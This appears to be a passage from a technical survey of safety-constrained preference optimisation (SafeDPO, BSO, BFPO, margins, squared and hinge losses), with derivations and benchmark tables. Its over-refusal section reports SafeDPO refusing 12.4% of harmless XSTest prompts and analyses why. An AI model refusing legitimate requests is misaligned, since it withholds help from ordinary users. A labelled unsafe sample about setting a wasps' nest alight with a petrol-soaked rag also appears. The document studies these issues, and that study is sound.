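UCPO's checker can detect a late tour, but deciding whether a language model's answer is dangerous takes judgement. Developers therefore often have people label a collection of answers once, then train on those labels. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds the feasibility-first order into this kind of training. Each record in its data contains a prompt, two answers, a label for the more helpful answer, and a safe or unsafe label for each answer. SafeDPO edits the pairs and then applies almost the ordinary DPO loss. It samples no answers during training and needs no separate models of helpfulness or harm.

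Kim and colleagues start from a *hard constraint*, which requires the policy to give every unsafe answer a probability of zero. Earlier methods such as Safe RLHF and SACPO use an *expected-cost constraint*, which limits only the average harm, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce some unsafe answers.

### From minus infinity to a rule for the data

The derivation replaces the helpfulness reward $r$ with a reward that equals $r$ for a safe answer and minus infinity for an unsafe one. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in DPO's optimal policy is then zero for every unsafe answer, so the new optimum is

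$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe,} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z(x)$ now sums over safe answers only.

Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft, and the reference policy gives each of four answers with probability 1/4. The helpfulness reward doesn't account for danger, and β is 1.

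| Answer | Label | Helpfulness reward | Optimal share, helpfulness only | Optimal share, unsafe answers at −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At dusk, push a petrol-soaked rag into the nest and light it." | Unsafe | 3 | 64% | 0% |
| "At dusk, puff wasp powder into the entrance. Wear gloves and a veil." | Safe | 2 | 24% | 88% |
| "Burn it." | Unsafe | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| "Call a pest controller." | Safe | 0 | 3% | 12% |

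The powder answer remains 7.4 times as likely as the pest-controller answer, because removing the unsafe answers does not change the relative probabilities of the safe ones.

Like DPO, SafeDPO trains on pairs. The labels in the data reflect $r$, but the derivation requires the labels that the new reward would have produced. If both answers are safe, the two rewards agree, so SafeDPO keeps the label. If only one is safe, the difference in reward is infinite, so under the Bradley–Terry model the safe answer wins with probability 1, whichever answer was more helpful. SafeDPO therefore swaps the labels if the unsafe answer was marked as the winner. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

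| Pair as annotated, more helpful answer first | Labels | Action | Pair used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder over pest controller | Safe, safe | Keep | Powder over pest controller |
| Powder over "burn it" | Safe, unsafe | Keep | Powder over "burn it" |
| Petrol over pest controller | Unsafe, safe | Swap | Pest controller over petrol |
| Petrol over "burn it" | Unsafe, unsafe | Drop | None |

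Every remaining pair follows the feasibility-first order. SafeDPO also subtracts a margin from $u$ in mixed pairs, which the next section covers. With or without the margin, the loss on a mixed pair keeps falling as $u$ grows and never reaches a minimum, so training approaches a probability of zero, but a real network does not reach it.

### How large would a finite penalty have to be?

To connect the infinite penalty to the hard constraint, Kim and colleagues subtract a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer and let $C$ grow. They make two assumptions. For every prompt, the reference policy must give safe answers a total probability of at least some δ above zero, and all rewards must lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. The optimal policy then gives unsafe answers a total probability of at most ε whenever

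$$C \;\ge\; (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose rewards span 10 units and β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments. If the reference policy is safe at least 1% of the time, a penalty of 11.15 is enough to limit unsafe answers to one in a thousand. Tightening the target to one in a million raises the penalty only to 11.84. If the reference policy is safe just one time in a million, meeting the original target requires a penalty of 12.07. With β = 1, the first case requires 21.5, because a higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference, which makes unsafe answers harder to remove.

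The term $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ corresponds to the flat penalty in the delivery-tour example. The logarithms account for the fact that the reference policy may favour unsafe answers and that the trained policy samples from all its answers instead of always choosing the best. The bound is conservative. In the wasps example, with a penalty of 5, it guarantees at most 12% unsafe answers, while the actual optimum has 1.8%.

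Kim and colleagues call the assumption about δ mild, since a model can always refuse. The logarithm makes this more plausible, because even a very rare refusal adds little to the penalty. But in practice a developer knows neither δ nor the range of rewards, and no finite $C$ brings ε to zero. A developer can apply the data rule without any of these numbers.

### What should happen to two unsafe answers?

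Kim and colleagues claim that the loss on the edited pairs equals the loss under the reward that assigns minus infinity to unsafe answers. Their proof works for pairs with at least one safe answer. For two unsafe answers, the Bradley–Terry model requires subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined. They avoid the subtraction by arguing that unsafe answers have zero weight under the new reward, so such pairs fall outside the distribution of preference data.

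Dropping unsafe pairs is a choice that makes the loss well defined, and it does not follow from the reward. The reward determines only which answer wins in a pair the dataset already contains. If a weight of zero were enough to exclude an answer from the data, it would also exclude mixed pairs, which the proof keeps.

A finite penalty $C$ gives a different result. The petrol answer then scores $3 - C$ and "burn it" scores $1 - C$. The difference is 2 however large $C$ becomes, so the petrol answer wins 88% of the time even in the limit. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive a family of safety losses from the same penalised reward, and the penalty again cancels when both answers are unsafe. They also drop such pairs, arguing that the optimal policy gives both answers almost no probability, so their relative order provides no useful gradient.

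This is true at the optimum but not at the start of training. At the start, a pair of unsafe answers has the same gradient weight as any other pair, one half, and an update on it would make the petrol answer more probable. The better reason to drop the pair is that its helpfulness label marks the more detailed of the two dangerous answers as preferred.

Dropping pairs in which both answers are unsafe removes any prompt that appears only with unsafe answers. The policy can then become safer on that prompt only by generalising from others. The assumption about δ does not prevent this, because it concerns answers that the reference policy could give, not answers that the dataset contains. The loss could be large, since the starting model in Kim and colleagues' experiments answers safely about 45% of the time, and two independent answers would both be unsafe in about 30% of cases. Adding a refusal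 to each such prompt would create mixed pairs, but could teach the policy to refuse more often.

The alternative is to rank unsafe answers against each other. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, do this in a baseline they call DPO-safe-first. The more helpful answer wins if both are safe; otherwise, the answer that annotators judged less harmful wins. For two unsafe answers, this is Deb's third rule, with degree of harm in place of minutes late. The method keeps every prompt, but when both answers are unsafe, the DPO gradient still pushes up the probability of the winning one.

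On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the baseline's average harmlessness score was −0.45, compared with 5.44 for Safe RLHF. Scores below zero count as unsafe. SafeDPO averaged 5.97 under the same scoring model, but it started from a different model, was tested on different prompts and used a margin, so its lead over the baseline cannot be attributed to the unsafe pairs alone.

### BFPO: the less helpful unsafe answer wins

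Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO), rank two unsafe answers without harm labels. They assume that a detailed harmful answer does more damage than a vague one, so the less helpful answer ranks higher. This puts "burn it" above the petrol answer, and the full order from best to worst is powder, pest controller, "burn it", petrol.

BFPO sets a target for each pair instead of pushing the answers apart without end. Let $y_h$ be the more helpful answer and $y_o$ the other, and let $s$ be the log-probability relative to the reference policy, as before. The loss is

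$$\left(s(y_h) - s(y_o) - \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

where τ plays the part of β and $t$ depends on the two safety labels:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative target means that the less helpful answer should gain. These values correspond to a reward that multiplies two terms:

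$$g(y) = (p_{\text{safe}} + E - 1)\,(p_{\text{help}} + \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, $E$ is the share of the policy's answers to that prompt that are safe, and $p_{\text{help}}$ is the probability that the answer beats another of the policy's answers on helpfulness. For a safe answer the first bracket is positive, so helpfulness raises the reward. For an unsafe answer it is negative (unless the policy is already entirely safe), so helpfulness lowers the reward. BFPO's order is strictly feasibility-first because it always ranks safe answers above unsafe ones.

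The gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe answers is finite, however, so how far BFPO suppresses unsafe answers depends on τ. With τ = 1, minimising its loss exactly over all six pairs of answers about wasps gives shares of 41%, 32%, 15% and 12% in the order above, so more than a quarter of the answers are still unsafe. Zhang and colleagues use τ = 0.01 in their main experiments, which makes the gap a hundred times wider and the unsafe share negligible at the optimum.

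The BFPO experiments trained the language model Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs about general helpfulness and 30,000 about safety. A classifier judged 95.2% of BFPO's answers to harmful prompts harmless, compared with 39.7% for DPO on a plain mixture of the same data. But IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, reached 89.8% on that mixture without BFPO's ranking, so most of the advantage over DPO seems to come from the form of the loss. Helpfulness scores on AlpacaEval were 13.3 for BFPO, 13.2 for IPO and 14.7 for DPO.

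A constant α in the formula for $t$ controls how strongly BFPO ranks two unsafe answers. The table of targets uses α = 0.5. Raising it to 0.9 increased the harmless share to 96.7% but cut the helpfulness score to 7.2, and lowering it to 0.1 gave 87.4% and 13.6. Because α shifts all four targets at once, these results don't isolate the effect of ranking unsafe pairs. At 0.9, the target for two safe answers falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so training only weakly favours the more helpful one.

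### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K

Kim and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Besides the labels that SafeDPO uses, annotators marked the less harmful answer in each pair. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned on the same dataset to imitate its answers, and it also served as the reference policy. SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and three versions of DPO all started from it:

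- DPO on the helpfulness labels.
- DPO on the harmlessness labels.
- DPO on the helpfulness labels after removing every pair with an unsafe winner.

For SACPO and its variant P-SACPO, the team tested models that the developers had published.

Each model answered every test prompt once. A cost model scored the answers for harm and a reward model scored them for helpfulness, both trained on human judgements. GPT-4 scored the answers separately. On the reward model's scale, the starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on the helpfulness labels scores 10.

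| Model | Harmless, cost model | Harmless, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, reward model | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10.00 | 4.32 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.52 | 6.69 |
| DPO, filtered pairs | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.08 | 5.43 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.23 | 7.68 |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.80 | 7.59 |
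| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 3.88 | 7.69 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.61 | 8.14 |

The counts in the appendix add up to 798 prompts, so the cost model rated 25 of SafeDPO's answers unsafe and GPT-4 rated none unsafe. With that many prompts, a true unsafe rate of up to about 0.4% could still have produced no unsafe answers. The result held across model sizes, with the cost model rating between 95.5% and 97.9% of answers harmless for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

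Filtering alone barely helped. It removes the pair in which the petrol answer beats the pest controller answer, but the more helpful answer wins in every pair that remains, so the model is never trained on a case in which a safe answer beats a more helpful unsafe one. SafeDPO's swapped pairs provide those cases. The margin accounts for only part of the difference, since SafeDPO was already about as safe as Safe RLHF without it.

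The row for harmlessness labels is also relevant to whether pairs of unsafe answers should be dropped or ranked. Those labels put the less harmful answer first in every pair, including pairs of unsafe answers, and the resulting model was much less safe than SafeDPO, even SafeDPO without a margin. This suggests that unsafe winners do some damage but doesn't prove it, because this version of DPO also ranked safe answers by harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Running SafeDPO twice, once with the unsafe pairs dropped and once with them ranked by harm, would test this directly. The result may differ when the policy generates its own pairs, since in UCPO's experiments with tours, whether fine-tuning worked at all depended on the ranking of late tours.

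Using fixed pairs also made training faster. SafeDPO took 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly 10 hours, including the time to train its reward and cost models, mostly because it generates and scores new answers throughout training.

The helpfulness ranking is less certain than the safety ranking. When Kim and colleagues switched to an older pair of scoring models, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. They attribute the gap to overoptimisation, since the older models closely resemble the ones Safe RLHF trains against. SafeDPO still had a higher share of harmless answers, at 96% compared with 91%.

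### Why people and automatic judges disagree about helpfulness

Kim and colleagues also asked five people to label answers from three of the models, two per model for each of 100 test questions.

| Model | Share labelled safe | Share labelled helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The human safety ratings agree with the automatic ones. SafeDPO leads Safe RLHF by about two answers in 200, so the two are effectively tied. But for helpfulness, people rated the starting model far above SafeDPO, while the reward model and GPT-4 both rated it far below.

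The reason is that the human raters and the annotators of the PKU dataset used "helpful" differently. The raters were instructed to ignore morality and personal safety when judging helpfulness. In one example, a user wants to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. Raters were to count an answer with tips for avoiding detection as helpful but harmful, and an answer about managing frustration as harmless but not helpful. The PKU annotators often labelled answers like the second one both safe and helpful, and the reward model learned from labels like these.

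GPT-4 scored helpfulness in a similar way. When asked about the best scams for taking people's money, the model trained on helpfulness labels listed eight scams, and GPT-4 rated its answer 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. SafeDPO advised against scams and suggested legal ways to earn money, and GPT-4 rated that answer 8 out of 10. An automatic helpfulness score therefore partly measures safety a second time.

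To separate the two, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare helpfulness only where both answers were safe. SafeDPO won 60% of these comparisons against Safe RLHF and 74% against SACPO. It also won 62% against DPO trained on the helpfulness labels, although the reward model had scored that DPO model more than twice as high. Even among safe answers, the judge may still be biased towards cautious ones.

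The drop in the human helpfulness ratings from 0.868 to 0.499 partly reflects how the raters defined helpfulness. Many of the test questions are requests for something harmful, and under that definition any model that declines them is less helpful. Testing SafeDPO on harmless questions would show whether it also withholds legitimate help.

### Over-refusal

XSTest, a benchmark for this purpose, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts resemble harmful requests, such as one asking how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge and counted both partial and full refusals of harmless prompts.

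| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, filtered pairs | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, while the other safety-trained models refused between 3 and 10. SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless prompts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Most people who ask a question that merely sounds dangerous have no harmful purpose, so refusing them withholds help without preventing harm.

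Kim and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to the hard constraint, saying that the model becomes cautious in borderline cases once unsafe answers are ruled out altogether. But the optimal policy in their derivation removes unsafe answers and leaves the relative probabilities of safe ones unchanged, so it would refuse a harmless question no more often than a model trained only for helpfulness. The over-refusal must therefore come from how the network generalises. When the safe answer in a mixed pair is a refusal, training makes refusals more likely, and that effect can spread to harmless prompts with similar wording.

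Cherednichenko and Klypa (*Suan*, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider test. They trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF data and tested them on four sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. SafeDPO was among the safest methods, but it refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. The comparison favours their own method, Suan, because they tuned its settings and left the others at published defaults. Ordinary DPO showed the same combination of strong safety, over-refusal and lower quality, so over-refusal can occur without a strict order.

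Ranking safe answers ahead of unsafe ones does not seem sufficient to cause over-refusal either. DPO-safe-first uses the same order, yet Liang and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 6.7% on ordinary factual questions, compared with 21.2% for Safe RLHF. DPO-safe-first was also much less safe, so its low refusal rate may reflect weaker suppression of unsafe answers. SafeDPO suppresses them more strongly, partly through its margin, which Kim and colleagues set to 10 for the comparison with other methods. Some of SafeDPO's over-refusal may therefore come from the margin rather than the order.

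## What does the margin do?

SafeDPO edits its pairs so that the safe answer wins every mixed pair. Kim and colleagues expected this alone to suppress unsafe answers only gradually, so in mixed pairs they also subtract a margin δ from the implicit reward gap:

$$L = -\log\sigma(u-\delta).$$

Pairs of two safe answers keep the ordinary loss, with δ = 0.

### The push lasts longer

The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Setting z = u − δ gives −σ(δ − u), so each gradient step moves the two answers apart with strength βσ(δ − u). Without a margin, δ = 0 and σ(δ − u) becomes σ(−u), the weight in ordinary DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that this weight starts at one half for every pair.

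| Weight σ(δ − u) | u = 0 | u = 5 | u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| δ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| δ = 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.5 |

At the start of training, a margin can at most double a pair's weight, since σ never exceeds 1. The effect is much larger later in training. At $u$ = 5, a pair with a margin of 5 has 75 times the weight of a pair without one. Mixed pairs therefore keep shaping the policy long after pairs of two safe answers have stopped having much effect.

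With β = 0.1, reaching $u$ = 5 means the winner's log-probability has risen by 50 relative to the loser's, which multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about 5 × 10²¹. If both answers are 100 tokens long and the change is split evenly between them and across their tokens, each token of the winner has become 28% more probable and each token of the loser 22% less. SafeDPO's margin of 10 doubles the relative gain in log-probability to 100.

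The margin can also be read as a change of reference policy. For a mixed pair, adding the margin gives the same loss as making the reference favour the safe answer by a further factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Training on mixed pairs therefore proceeds as if the policy had started out far less safe than its reference.

Some papers use "margin" for a data filter, the minimum rating gap a pair needs to enter the training set. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that the rating gap does not by itself change a pair's initial weight. UCPO's scaling factors multiply the gap in log-probability instead of shifting it.

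### Does the margin change the optimum?

Kim and colleagues claim that the loss has the same optimal solutions for every margin δ ≥ 0. In their proof, they argue that the margin is absent from pairs of two safe answers, and that in mixed pairs the optimal policy already gives the unsafe answer zero probability, so a wider margin does not change the optimal solutions.

For a mixed pair that the safe answer always wins, this is right, because the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, whatever the margin.

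The claim fails when labels for similar pairs disagree. Suppose annotators have reversed the safety labels in 5% of a group of similar pairs, and the network cannot tell which ones. In a reversed pair the unsafe answer counts as the winner, and the margin points the wrong way too. If $u$ is the gap in favour of the answer that is really safe, the average loss is

$$-0.95\,\log\sigma(u-\delta)\;-\;0.05\,\log\sigma(-u-\delta),$$

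which is lowest where 0.95 σ(δ − u) = 0.05 σ(δ + u). Without a margin, the best $u$ is ln 19, or 2.94. With a margin of 5 it is 7.89, and with a margin of 10 it is 12.89. The optimum moves because the reversed pairs were already pushing at nearly full strength, while the margin revives the correct pairs, whose weight had faded.

The margin shifts the optimum towards safe answers. With β = 1, it raises the odds of a safe answer against an unsafe one, relative to the reference, from 19 to about 2,670. With β = 0.1, the unsafe answer is extremely rare at the optimum with or without the margin, unless the reference strongly favoured it, and the margin mainly moves the optimal policy further from the reference.

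The claim also assumes that the policy can adjust every answer independently, which a network cannot do. In the wasps example, the pest controller is preferred to petrol, which is a mixed pair, and the powder is preferred to the pest controller, where both answers are safe. Suppose that a single parameter $t$ controls how readily the model refers people to a professional. Raising $t$ widens the first gap by $t$ and narrows the second by $t$. The total loss is −log σ(t − δ) − log σ(−t), which is smallest at $t$ = δ/2. This is 0 without a margin and 5 with a margin of 10. At $t$ = 5, the implied probability that powder beats the pest controller is 0.7%, although powder is labelled the more helpful answer. A real network has billions of parameters and the conflict is rarely this direct, but a margin on mixed pairs could produce over-refusal in this way.

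### SafeDPO's experiments with the margin

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO with margins of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the share of harmless answers stayed high throughout. They take this as support for the claim that the margin does not move the optimum and mainly affects the course of training. But they also describe SafeDPO without a margin as comparable to Safe RLHF, which left about 11% of answers unsafe. SafeDPO with a margin of 10 left about 3% unsafe, a considerable difference in the final model. Three epochs of training stop well short of any optimum, so a result about the optimum is of little use in predicting where training ends up.

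Helpfulness deteriorated at a margin of 50. Kim and colleagues explain that the weight σ(δ − u) is then close to 1, so training suppresses unsafe answers at full strength, which is known to make language models degenerate. This is only part of the explanation, because the weight also starts at 0.99995 with a margin of 10, which did no such harm. The larger margin keeps the weight close to 1 for longer. With β = 0.1, a margin of 50 does so until the gap in log-probability approaches 500.

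Most of that gap has to come from the loser, because a fluent model already gives many of the winner's tokens a high probability. In a loser of 100 tokens, each token has to become up to 150 times less likely, and most of those tokens are ordinary words that safe answers also need. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a related problem in a small model, where DPO pushed down already improbable regions disproportionately hard. A very large margin makes DPO keep pushing for longer.

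Kim and colleagues also added the margin to the three DPO baselines without swapping any labels. (Their figures without a margin differ by about a point from those in the main comparison.)

| Training pairs | Harmless, δ = 0 | Harmless, δ = 10 | Helpfulness, δ = 0 | Helpfulness, δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 51.6% | 10.00 | 9.18 |
| Helpfulness labels, unsafe winners removed | 50.5% | 62.1% | 9.04 | 8.82 |
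| Harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 93.9% | 1.04 | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | – | 97.2% | – | 4.86 |

They call the gains modest and conclude that the swap accounts for most of the improvement. The first two rows support this. The second row is SafeDPO without the swapped pairs, and even with the margin it ends 35 points lower.

The third row shows a large gain, with the share of unsafe answers falling from 23% to 6%. Harmlessness labels should already put the safe answer first in mixed pairs, so there the margin reinforces a correct order. The rise in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the reward model partly scores safety.

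The first row also bears on how to handle pairs of two unsafe answers. When an unsafe answer wins a mixed pair, the formula adds the margin instead of subtracting it. With δ = 10, the pair's starting weight drops to 0.00005, which effectively deletes the pair. The main difference between the first row and the second is therefore that the first still includes pairs of two unsafe answers. The model trained on them was 10 points less safe, which supports SafeDPO's decision to drop them.

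### BSO derives the margin from a penalty

Nguyen and colleagues object that SafeDPO introduces its margin as a heuristic. In May 2026 they derived it from the reward with a finite penalty $C$ on unsafe answers. Take a mixed pair and let $v$ be the implicit reward gap in favour of the safe answer. At the optimum for the penalised reward,

$$v = r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{unsafe}} + C.$$

BSO trains the policy to match this gap. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a distance-like measure built from a convex function called the generator. With the logistic generator, the loss has the same formula as SafeDPO's, except that $C$ replaces δ.

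On the original helpfulness labels, $C$ has the meaning given in the derivation. The petrol answer has a reward of 3 and the pest controller answer has a reward of 0, so petrol wins 95% of comparisons. The loss is −log σ(v − C) when the pest controller wins and −log σ(C − v) when petrol does. The expected loss is lowest at $v$ = C − 3. With $C$ = 5, the pest controller gains 2 on petrol. With $C$ = 2, it loses 1 because the penalty is too small to offset the difference in helpfulness. Each unit of $C$ therefore shifts the optimum by one. The optimum does not move in this way under SafeDPO because the swap has removed the pairs that petrol won.

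BSO, however, also trains on swapped data. A large $C$ makes the full objective numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues apply the swap-and-drop rule and keep a moderate $C$ in the loss. Their theorems do not cover this version. The proofs average over the original helpfulness preferences, in which either answer can win, and one step exchanges winner and loser using the probability of each order. After the swap, the unsafe answer never wins, so no preferences counter the push against it and no finite $v$ is optimal. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a "surrogate objective" and say, without proof, that it preserves the safety guarantees. With the logistic generator, it does approach a policy with no unsafe answers, as SafeDPO does. That policy is the optimum for an infinite penalty, and the $C$ in the loss affects only how training approaches it.

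The theorems cover one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, at least in form. DPO on helpfulness labels, with a margin and no swap, is BSO's logistic loss on the original data. With $C$ = 10 and β = 0.1, the optimum should contain almost no unsafe answers, because the difference in helpfulness would cancel the penalty only if judges preferred the unsafe answer 99.995% of the time. Yet 48% of that model's answers were unsafe. The theorems assume unlimited capacity and data covering every pair, while the dataset has one helpfulness label per pair. When that label favours the unsafe answer, the margin suppresses the pair's effect on training but doesn't teach the model to prefer the safe answer.

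In its main experiments BSO uses a different generator, with a setting λ that controls how strongly mixed pairs count. The logistic weight can never exceed 1. The weight with the new generator is

$$\frac{R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}}{4}, \qquad R = e^{C-u}.$$

When both answers in a pair are safe, $C$ drops out and the pair's gradient weight starts at one half, as in DPO. With the preferred settings, $C$ = 30 and λ = 0.2, the weight for a mixed pair (one safe answer and one unsafe) starts at about 10¹⁵. The training code clips the gradient to a norm of 10, which prevents enormous steps, but mixed pairs still determine the direction of the update in almost any batch that contains one.

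The weight also never decays to zero. It falls to 0.38 shortly after $u$ passes $C$, then rises again because the second term grows. If the same output in a pair is always labelled the winner, the loss has no lower bound. In the original data, opposite labels would counteract this, but the swap removes them from mixed pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues varied $C$ from 5 to 50 on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Small values improved safety only slightly, 30 gave the best balance, and results declined from 40 upwards. In their interpretation, the penalty should separate safe from unsafe outputs without overwhelming helpfulness. But on swapped data the labels already separate the two, and $C$ acts through the weights. The value of 30 is also specific to this generator, so it cannot guide the choice of SafeDPO's margin. Raising λ had a similar effect: results declined gradually at 0.3 and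 0.5 and collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0.

At the best settings, BSO was both safer and more helpful than SafeDPO on this model and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both methods use the swap and the margin, so the gain more likely comes from the new generator.

### Losses that stop at a target

The logistic loss always favours a wider gap between winner and loser, because its gradient with respect to the gap shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Other losses set a finite target for the gap. A hinge loss, such as the ranking term in SLiC-HF, has a constant gradient until the winner leads by the target amount and zero gradient after that. A squared loss, as in IPO and BFPO, has a gradient proportional to the distance from the target, and it narrows the gap if the gap exceeds the target.

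The table compares the push on a pair under four losses. The last two columns give the best $u$ when the safe answer always wins and when 5% of labels are reversed.

| Loss | u = 0 | u = 4 | u = 10 | Best u, clean labels | Best u, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no margin | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.00005 | none | 2.94 |
| Logistic, margin 5 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.007 | none | 7.89 |
| Hinge, target 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 or more | 5 |
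| Squared, ½(u − 5)² | 5 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 4.5 |

A few wrong labels barely move the two finite targets. But these targets leave unsafe answers with some probability even with perfect labels, so neither loss can meet a hard constraint, however long training lasts.

Kim and colleagues propose extending SafeDPO to other losses, including IPO, by applying the same swap and margin. They say the extension inherits all the guarantees, but not all of them hold for a squared loss such as IPO's. Subtracting a margin of δ moves the minimum from 5 to 5 + δ, so the margin changes the optimum even when every label is right. They have not tested this extension.

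Results with squared losses vary. In the comparison by Cherednichenko and Klypa, IPO kept over-refusal low and answers helpful but made models only slightly safer, while DPO made them much safer. In the BFPO experiments, IPO was far safer than DPO. Different training data could explain this, as could the size of IPO's target gap, which is 1/(2κ) in log-probability relative to the reference, where κ is a setting. The target is 5 for κ = 0.1 and 50 for κ = 0.01.

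Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, gives the margin the opposite sign. Its preference term is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + \tau\big),$$

with τ = 1, so a pair loses its influence sooner than it would without the margin. A second term pulls both answers back towards their reference probabilities with a force that cannot exceed a fixed limit. If the reference does not already favour the winner, and each answer's probability can move freely, the two forces balance once the winner is roughly 7 to 13 times as likely as the loser. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 pushes the odds many orders of magnitude further.

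Suan nevertheless came close to DPO in safety and refused fewer harmless requests. A very large gap between safe and unsafe answers therefore seems unnecessary for most of the safety gain. It is unclear how much the reversed margin contributes. For values of τ from 0.5 to 3, the success rate of harmful prompts stayed between 9.8% and 12.3% on a test of 100 prompts, and the sweep did not include zero or an ordinary margin.

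### Margins that grow with the reward gap

Margins entered preference optimisation as a way to improve general answer quality. In 2024, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced offset DPO, which requires a wider gap when the preference is stronger. SimPO, from the same year, uses one fixed margin for all pairs. AlphaDPO, as *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes it, adapts the margin to a blend of the policy's and the reference policy's behaviour. None of them singles out mixed pairs, as SafeDPO does. (Some safety methods go further and set a margin for each category of harm.)

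In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) retrained several of these methods on the same preference data, which included how strongly annotators preferred the winning answer. The table shows how often a reward model rated each method's answers above those of plain DPO on 800 prompts, counting ties as half a win.

| Method | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
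|---|---|---|
| DPO, margin proportional to stated strength | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Offset DPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Khorasani and colleagues' full method | 61.5% | 65.3% |

On the smaller model, none of the first three methods was distinguishable from DPO. On the larger one, only the proportional margin and SimPO clearly beat DPO, and SimPO also averages over answer length and drops the reference policy. The full method averages over length too, and divides the gap minus the margin by a number it learns for each prompt. Without that learned number, its score on the larger model fell to 56.6%. A margin alone seems to add little to general quality. These data have no safety labels, so the results do not show how the same margins would affect violations.

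RWPO (October 2026), the reward-weighted method for routing and packing by Zhang and colleagues, obtains a gap that depends on reward without subtracting anything. For every pair of solutions, it includes the loss in both directions, as if each had beaten the other once, and gives the correct direction more weight. If the reward difference is $g$ times the batch average, the weights are 1 + λg and 1. The loss is then lowest when the better solution leads in length-adjusted log-probability by

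$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+\lambda g).$$

With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the paper's values for the problem of collecting prizes on a limited travel budget, an average pair has a target of 8.1. The target is 22 for a pair with four times the average difference and about 1 for a pair with a tenth of the average difference. These targets are finite for the same reason that reversed labels produce a finite optimum, except that here the reversal is deliberate. For an average pair, it is equivalent to reversing 40% of the labels.

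On that problem, policies trained with RWPO on 100 stops and tested on 1,000 collected 13.9% less than a conventional solver, while those trained with unweighted preferences collected 64.4% less. During training, the average reward of sampled solutions rose smoothly with RWPO but fluctuated widely with unweighted preferences. The comparison with the solver does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the reversed direction.

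Mixed pairs never arise under RWPO's masks. If the formula were applied to one, any finite difference in reward would give a finite target, so the infeasible solution would keep some probability, as it does under a finite penalty.

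## Can the loss fall while violations become more likely?

The loss can fall while violations become more likely, because a pairwise loss such as DPO's depends only on the relative probability of the two outputs in each pair. It has no term for the total probability of violating a constraint, and much of that probability may come from outputs that appear in no pair.

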